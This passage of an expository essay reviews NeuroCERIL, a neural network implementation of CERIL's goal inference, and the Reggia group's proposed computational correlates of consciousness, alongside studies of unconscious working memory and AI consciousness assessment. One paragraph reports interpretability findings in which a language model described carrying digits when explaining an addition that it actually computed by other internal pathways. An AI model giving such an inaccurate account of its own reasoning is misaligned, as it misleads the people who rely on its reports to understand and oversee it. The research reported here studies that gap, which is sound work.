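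NeuroCERIL adds a class system and exception handling to NeuroLISP. The class system lets a programmer define types of records with named parts, so a single record can hold a hypothesis's goal, objects and next prediction. Exception handling specifies what the program should do when an operation fails. For example, if no rule begins with the action that has just occurred, the lookup fails and the program moves on.

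### How NeuroCERIL infers a goal

Unlike CERIL, NeuroCERIL takes one action at a time, forms hypotheses about its cause and checks what they predict. One of its rules is that the intention to relocate an object can cause a grasp, then a move, then a release, all with the same gripper. Suppose the demonstrator moves a red block to the edge of the table:

1. She grasps the block with her left hand. The program looks up the rules that begin with a grasp and finds "relocate". It forms the hypothesis that she wants to relocate the red block, and predicts that her left hand will move next.
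2. Her left hand moves to the edge of the table. This fits the prediction and supplies the destination, so the program now predicts a release. If her right hand had moved instead, the hypothesis would have failed.
3. Her left hand lets go. Every prediction has come true, and the program infers the intention to relocate the red block to the edge of the table.
4. The program now treats this intention as though it were an observed action, and looks up the rules that begin with "relocate". One of them describes a swap, in which a person sets one object aside, puts a second in its place and then puts the first where the second had been. The program therefore predicts that another object will go to the red block's old position.

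The program also keeps track of the shortest explanation so far. After the release, it can explain the demonstration as one intention or as three separate actions. One intention is shorter, so the program records a pointer to it. When the demonstration ends, the program follows its pointers back to the beginning and returns a single explanation with the fewest goals. Unlike CERIL, it doesn't have to list all the alternatives.

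### Tests and limits

Davis and colleagues tested NeuroCERIL on 11 demonstrations of the dock and block tasks, each containing 7 to 39 actions. Every explanation it produced was equivalent to CERIL's shortest one. The simulations took about 354,000 to 1.98 million steps, or roughly 42,000 to 51,000 per action. Running time and memory use both grew approximately in proportion to the demonstration's length.

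CERIL's requirements grew faster than that, but NeuroCERIL's advantage comes from its procedure, which a programmer could also implement without neurons. CERIL also does more work, because it returns every top-level cover. The three longest demonstrations repeat the same grasp, move and release with different blocks. Growth could be steeper for a demonstration that required tracking many competing hypotheses.

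The neural version is much slower than CERIL. A million steps took about 88 minutes on the group's desktop computer, so the "UM" block demonstration would take nearly three hours, whereas CERIL needed less than a second.

Davis and colleagues also measured how long NeuroCERIL needed its memories, using a demonstration in which a spare replaced a failed drive. They counted a memory as "living" from when the network stored it until the network last retrieved it. Living memories never exceeded 20% of those stored, which the researchers compare to the rapid turnover of human working memory.

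The resemblance is limited, however. The network stored 341 attractors during this demonstration, so 20% could be as many as 68, whereas people can hold about four separate items in working memory. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a single item might involve several attractors. NeuroCERIL also keeps memories it has finished with in the same store as its programs and rules, which can gradually degrade as a result.

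NeuroCERIL covers only part of what the robot does. It takes the symbolic transcript of a demonstration as input, and people wrote both its causal rules and the program that applies them. A rule's actions must occur in a fixed order without interruption, so the program couldn't follow someone who starts a second task with her right hand while her left is still moving a block. NeuroCERIL also has no planning stage, and the group did not test it on the physical robot.

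Other experiments suggest that a neural planner is feasible. In *Tunable Neural Encoding of a Symbolic Robotic Manipulation Algorithm*, Katz, Akshay and colleagues (2021) programmed the neural virtual machine to restack blocks in a robot simulation. But the group has not combined goal inference, planning and movement in one neural system.

### How much of the computational gap remains

We can say how NeuroCERIL represents the faulty drive and holds on to a pending sub-goal, which we can't yet do for a technician's brain. A particular pattern of activity stands for the drive, and altered connections store a pending prediction, which the network can retrieve when the next action arrives. We can trace the whole inference down to gates and weights, which is real progress on the gap as the group defined it.

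The group's work explains how a neural network can run an algorithm that people wrote for it. Theorists had shown by 1991 that neural networks can in principle carry out any computation, so some network had to be capable of CERIL's reasoning. The group's achievement was to do it with mechanisms that have some basis in neuroscience, such as gating and rapid changes to connections. But because the group's neural computers are so general, running one theory of inference on them gives no reason to prefer that theory to another. With enough neurons, they could run CERIL's less human-like search just as well.

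The brain also has no programmer, so a full explanation would have to cover how a network acquires such a procedure. The group began studying this with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries things out and receives rewards for success. In *Reinforcement-based Program Induction in a Neural Virtual Machine* (2020), Katz, Gupta and Reggia trained their machine to find the largest element of a list, filter a list and reverse it. Gentili and colleagues add that it later learned to sort lists, and that practice improved an imperfect human-written program for stacking blocks in simulation. These procedures are much simpler than inferring someone's goals, and NeuroCERIL did not learn its own procedure this way.

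Large language models have gone much further in learning to reason. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that when it rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning and re-examine its own steps. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, but nobody had programmed it with a procedure for solving the problems.

In some cases, researchers can now work out what such a network is doing internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin", and when the team substituted the representation of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the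 total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Researchers therefore can't take a model's account of its reasoning as a description of the mechanism. The team's method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

We therefore have a complete account of one program that people installed in a network, and partial accounts of what networks learn through training. Even a complete account of a language model might not apply to the brain. Most language models rely on attention, which gives them access to many earlier words at once, and Davis and colleagues consider such mechanisms biologically implausible. Some newer models instead store part of their input in rapidly changing weights, using rules similar to the store-erase rule. This makes them more like NeuroCERIL,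 but only experiments on brains can show whether people hold a half-finished plan in the same way.

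## From working-memory mechanisms to correlates of consciousness

In 2019, Reggia and colleagues modelled working memory, which they take to be conscious, and looked for the mechanisms the model could not work without. They proposed those mechanisms as candidate correlates of consciousness, rather than taking candidates from an existing theory. Researchers who model consciousness on computers usually start with a feature they think is important, such as a robot's model of itself, and simulate it.

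Reggia's group chose working memory partly because psychologists and philosophers widely regard it as conscious. A person subtracting 196 from 425 in her head can say which numbers she is holding and when she borrows from the tens. Working memory is also limited enough to model. Its goal-directed control looks very different from unconscious vision or the control of muscles, so the group thought it "highly likely" that the mechanisms would differ too, though its models did not test this.

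### Three candidates

In 2018, *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* proposed a single correlate, top-down gating, in which one module turns the activity or learning of other modules on and off. For example, when a person hears a few words and wants to remember them, gates let the words into working memory and keep her speech areas quiet. If she only has to repeat them aloud, the gates do the reverse. The group thinks that such operations correspond to mental steps people can report, and that control over one's own memory contributes to a sense of agency.

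The 2019 and 2020 papers add two more candidates. One is the itinerant attractor sequence, a learned series of activity patterns that a network visits in turn. The group notes that a thought seems to need about a tenth of a second to become conscious. An attractor can hold activity steady for that long before the network moves to the next, so the sequence would form a train of thought.

The other is very fast weight change. Someone told to "add 16 to 17" remembers the numbers after one hearing and can drop them once she has the answer. Most artificial networks, by contrast, learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights over repeated examples.

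These proposals differ from the better-known theories, though both could be true. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The group's mechanisms concern how a network holds and controls information more than how widely it spreads. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when another state represents it. Models based on these theories contain networks that monitor one another, whereas a gate changes what another network does. Some attention models locate consciousness in the brain's internal copy of the command to attend. Gating might include attention, but it also determines when a network learns and forgets.

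### Can working memory be unconscious?

Reggia and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was an open question whether working memory also holds unconscious content. Psychologists study this by showing people something barely visible and testing their memory for it a few seconds later.

In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues flashed a faint square in one of 20 positions, followed by a pattern that made it hard to see. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 participants gave its position, guessing if necessary, and rated how well they had seen it. When they reported not seeing it at all, they still chose the exact position 22.4% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

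Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields count against the possibility that some participants glimpsed the square and wrongly reported that they hadn't, and against the possibility that they guessed its position immediately and then consciously remembered the guess. When participants saw the square, a change in brain rhythms lasted throughout the delay. This change was absent when they did not see it, even if they answered correctly, and the researchers could find no trace of the chosen position until about the time of the response.

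Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, which tested 531 people in 19 laboratories. Participants had to remember the orientation of a striped patch for two seconds. When they reported not seeing the patch, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who were better at detecting the patch also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.228), so partial awareness may explain some of the effect. But the researchers' regression still predicted 52.1% accuracy for someone who couldn't detect the patch at all.

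Vadillo and colleagues conclude that working memory can operate on unconscious information. FORRT's replication database entry, *Working memory without consciousness*, lists the outcome as "mixed". An earlier meta-analysis by Gambarota, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2022), in *Unconscious Visual Working Memory*, also supported the effect, but the size of the effect varied with the method. According to the preprint *Unmasking Unconscious Working Memory using a Bias-Free Face Ensemble Paradigm*, earlier research had neither confirmed nor refuted the effect definitively. One difficulty is that people differ in how much they have to see before they say they saw something.

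On balance, some unconscious storage seems likely. There is less evidence that people can do much with what they store:

- Tal and Mudrik (2024) ran two large experiments to replicate an earlier finding that people can add digits they are unaware of, and found no such effect.
- Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2022), in *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, report that the brain can pick out relevant unseen information but does not give it priority in working memory.
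- In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (2025), participants did not move their attention away from an expected location when unseen information called for it.

This pattern supports the group's original proposal. If people can store information unconsciously but need consciousness to manipulate it flexibly, then the control of working memory is a better place to look for correlates of consciousness than storage. The pattern gives less support to the proposal about fast weight changes, which are a way of storing information.

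The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a co-author of the experiment with the faint square, still thinks consciousness and working memory are closely connected. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) discussed recordings in which information entered working memory in an all-or-none way, which he takes to be a signature of consciousness. But he described the human studies of unconscious working memory as "a new challenge".

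### Do unconscious processes use the same mechanisms?

Even if all working memory were conscious, its mechanisms would meet the group's definition of a correlate only if they were absent from unconscious processing. Reggia and colleagues concede that attractors in general do not meet this requirement. Spinal cord circuits that generate rhythmic movements plausibly have attractor states, and nobody supposes that these circuits are conscious.

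In 2020 the group therefore specified that the attractors must form a learned sequence, help to control behaviour and working memory, and represent cognitive states used in reasoning. The last condition rules out the spinal cord, but only by specifying what the mechanism is for, since the spinal cord could have the same mechanism. A practised typist's fingers also follow learned sequences, mostly without her attention. *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory* (2019) reports that people can retain several unseen items and the order in which they appeared. This suggests that remembering a sequence can be unconscious, though the experiment doesn't show that the brain uses attractor sequences to do it.

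The group's own card-playing network, GALIS, has a related problem. Its attractor sequences store the instructions for playing in what the 2019 paper calls a procedural memory. In people, procedural memory underlies skills we can use without being able to describe, such as riding a bicycle. The group could reply that people follow unfamiliar instructions consciously until doing so becomes a habit, but GALIS has no such transition.

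The evidence against fast weight changes is more direct. To explain their results, Trübutschek and colleagues simulated an attractor network whose connections strengthened briefly after use. In some trials, the stored pattern became active again during the delay, as it seemed to when people had seen the square. In others, it stayed silent until a recall signal revived it, and the network still performed above chance. Temporary changes in the connections accounted for both conscious and unconscious memory. The simulation used a theory of working memory that the 2019 paper cited to support its own proposal. The simulated changes, unlike the group's, are not Hebbian, but the group defines its candidate mainly by speed.

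The evidence on gating is mixed. Priming experiments examine how an unseen stimulus affects the response to a later, visible one. *Unconscious priming shares a common resource pool with the manipulation subsystem* (2022) reports that priming weakened when people had to manipulate more items in working memory, but not when they only had to hold more. Unconscious processing may therefore draw on some of the same resources as conscious control. *Unconsciously triggered cognitive conflict influences perceptual choice in active and sedentary individuals* (2024) suggests more broadly that many aspects of cognitive control may not be unique to consciousness. Reggia's group also planned to use a gate to choose which way the robot's wrist turns, a choice people rarely make consciously.

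Part of the problem is how the group selected its candidates. In the 2019 paper, it looked for mechanisms that distinguished its model from "other contemporary neural networks in general", but a mechanism can be rare in artificial networks and still be common in the unconscious parts of the brain. Comparing seen with unseen squares is closer to what the definition requires, because the task stays the same while awareness changes.

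The three mechanisms are also necessary only for a particular design. On the traditional view of working memory, neurons hold an item by continuing to fire, which requires no change in their connections. Long short-term memory networks, a design from the 1990s, use gates but keep their weights fixed after training. The 2019 paper mentions earlier neural systems that could in principle compute anything without relying on the three mechanisms.

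### Were three mechanisms enough?

In 2019 the group predicted that these mechanisms would be enough to rebuild CERIL's reasoning in neural networks. They wrote that success would support the claim that the mechanisms are important correlates of consciousness.

NeuroCERIL supports much of the first part. It uses gating, learned attractors and one-step learning, and its explanations matched CERIL's shortest ones. Davis and colleagues describe its class system and exception handling as innovations, but both use the same kinds of gates and learned associations as the rest of the network. But NeuroCERIL does no planning, so the prediction remains untested for half of CERIL's reasoning.

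The prediction was also fairly safe, because the group had designed its neural virtual machine to run any program, given enough neurons. The only real doubt was whether CERIL's reasoning would fit in a network of practical size, and the goal-inference part did.

That result concerns what the mechanisms can compute. A programmer could use the same gates, attractors and fast weights to simulate the reflex that narrows the pupil, and this would not be a reason to think the reflex is conscious. Linking the mechanisms to experience would require evidence that they operate when people are conscious of something and not when they are unconscious of it. Building more programs from the mechanisms can't provide that evidence. Davis and colleagues make the more modest claim that NeuroCERIL is relevant to research on consciousness because it runs human-like algorithms in a brain-inspired network.

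### Simulating consciousness and producing it

By 2019 the group had turned from the prospect of a phenomenally conscious machine toward access consciousness, and in 2020 it distinguished two goals. In simulated consciousness, a computer model reproduces some aspect of consciousness or of the behaviour and brain activity that go with it. Instantiated consciousness would mean a machine that actually has experiences.

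Most research on artificial consciousness, including the group's, concerns simulated consciousness. Reggia and colleagues thought it could still make AI more useful, for example by helping machines cope with unfamiliar situations, which people tend to handle by thinking consciously. They saw no compelling evidence that instantiated consciousness is possible and no proof that it is impossible. They hoped that creating a conscious machine and confirming that it was conscious would lead to better criteria for deciding which animals and machines are conscious, but confirming it would already require good criteria.

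As the group became more cautious about machines, it made a stronger claim about people. In its 2020 paper, it proposed that the fundamental function of consciousness is to support working memory and the rapid learning it involves. By the paper's definition of "function", this means that consciousness causes these abilities and is largely necessary for them, whereas a correlate only has to accompany them. Experiments on unconscious storage are therefore a more serious problem for the 2020 hypothesis than for the search for correlates. The failure to find unconscious addition counts in favour of the hypothesis.

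### Could a robot report an experience?

The 2018 paper suggests that CERIL's ability to explain its actions will matter for machine consciousness because psychologists accept verbal reports as evidence of awareness. In the experiment with the faint square, reports were informative because participants could say that they had or hadn't seen it, and the two answers went with different brain activity. CERIL has no equivalent of the second answer, because it never denies being aware of information that it uses correctly.

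CERIL's explanations also give reasons for its actions and make no claim about experience. If someone asks why the robot closed a valve, it answers with the reason. The programmer who wrote its phrases could add "and I was aware of closing it", but that addition would reflect only the programmer's choice and would not be evidence that the robot was aware.

Language models have the opposite problem, since they learn to describe experiences fluently from human writing. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. CERIL would do very well on a comparable test, because a change to its plan directly changes its explanation. So although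 an accurate report of an internal state is better evidence of experience than fluent talk, it does not establish experience.

### Inferred intentions and meaning

CERIL's "intentions" are the goals it infers. They are distinct from intentionality, which in philosophy means the property of being about something. A technician's belief that the drive has failed has intentionality because it is about the drive, but it is not an intention. CERIL can infer the right goal whether or not its symbols mean anything to the robot.

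Some researchers think symbols get their meaning from grounding, their connection to the world through the senses. In 2008 the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers argued that a robot's ability to ground its symbols in its stream of sensory data is a correlate of consciousness. The 2018 paper calls this controversial and cites a 2012 article by Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio, who put more weight on the full richness of the sensory signal.

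Pentti Haikonen reverses the connection, arguing that a machine can truly understand the world only if its symbols are grounded in qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Reggia's group finds this compelling. On Kuipers's view, we could look for grounding as a sign of consciousness, but on Haikonen's, we would have to know that a machine was conscious before we could say that it understood its symbols.

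The group's systems don't help settle this. A programmer supplied the descriptions that connect CERIL's symbols to physical objects, and NeuroCERIL receives only symbols.

### Reception and newer methods

*Consciousness in Humanoid Robots* (Chella, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the journal collection that contained the 2018 paper. It presented the group's work as "a methodological strategy" and repeated the group's suggestion about the control of working memory without assessing the evidence. In another article in the collection, Riccardo Manzotti and Chella were much less sympathetic to this kind of research. They grouped approaches based on cognitive mechanisms and embodiment with several others as "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness", and argued that all of them commit an "intermediate level fallacy". Roughly, they object that these approaches look for consciousness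 at a level between physical processes and experience. A computational correlate belongs to such a level, though the group can reply that a correlate only has to accompany experience.

The basic assumption about working memory also remains unsettled. Landínez Martínez, Montoya Arenas and Pineda (2022), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, reviewed 113 articles on three theoretical frameworks and described the relationship between working memory and consciousness as still unclear.

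Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness now usually begin with theories developed from research on people. In 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues described a method of deriving indicators from several such theories and checking a system's design against them. One indicator is a workspace that makes information available to many specialised modules. No single indicator is decisive, and the method depends on the assumption that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness.

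Dehaene and Naccache (2026) applied workspace theory to an AI model that Anthropic had studied. They concluded that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, and proposed further tests based on experiments with people. But they urged caution because the model's anatomy and sense of self differ from those of people, and it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events.

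Their approach has an advantage over the group's because workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious processing, but the group's approach could in principle find mechanisms that no existing theory mentions. The two approaches can also give different results for the same machine. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it lacks one of Reggia's three candidates. NeuroCERIL has all three, but nobody has shown that it has a global workspace.
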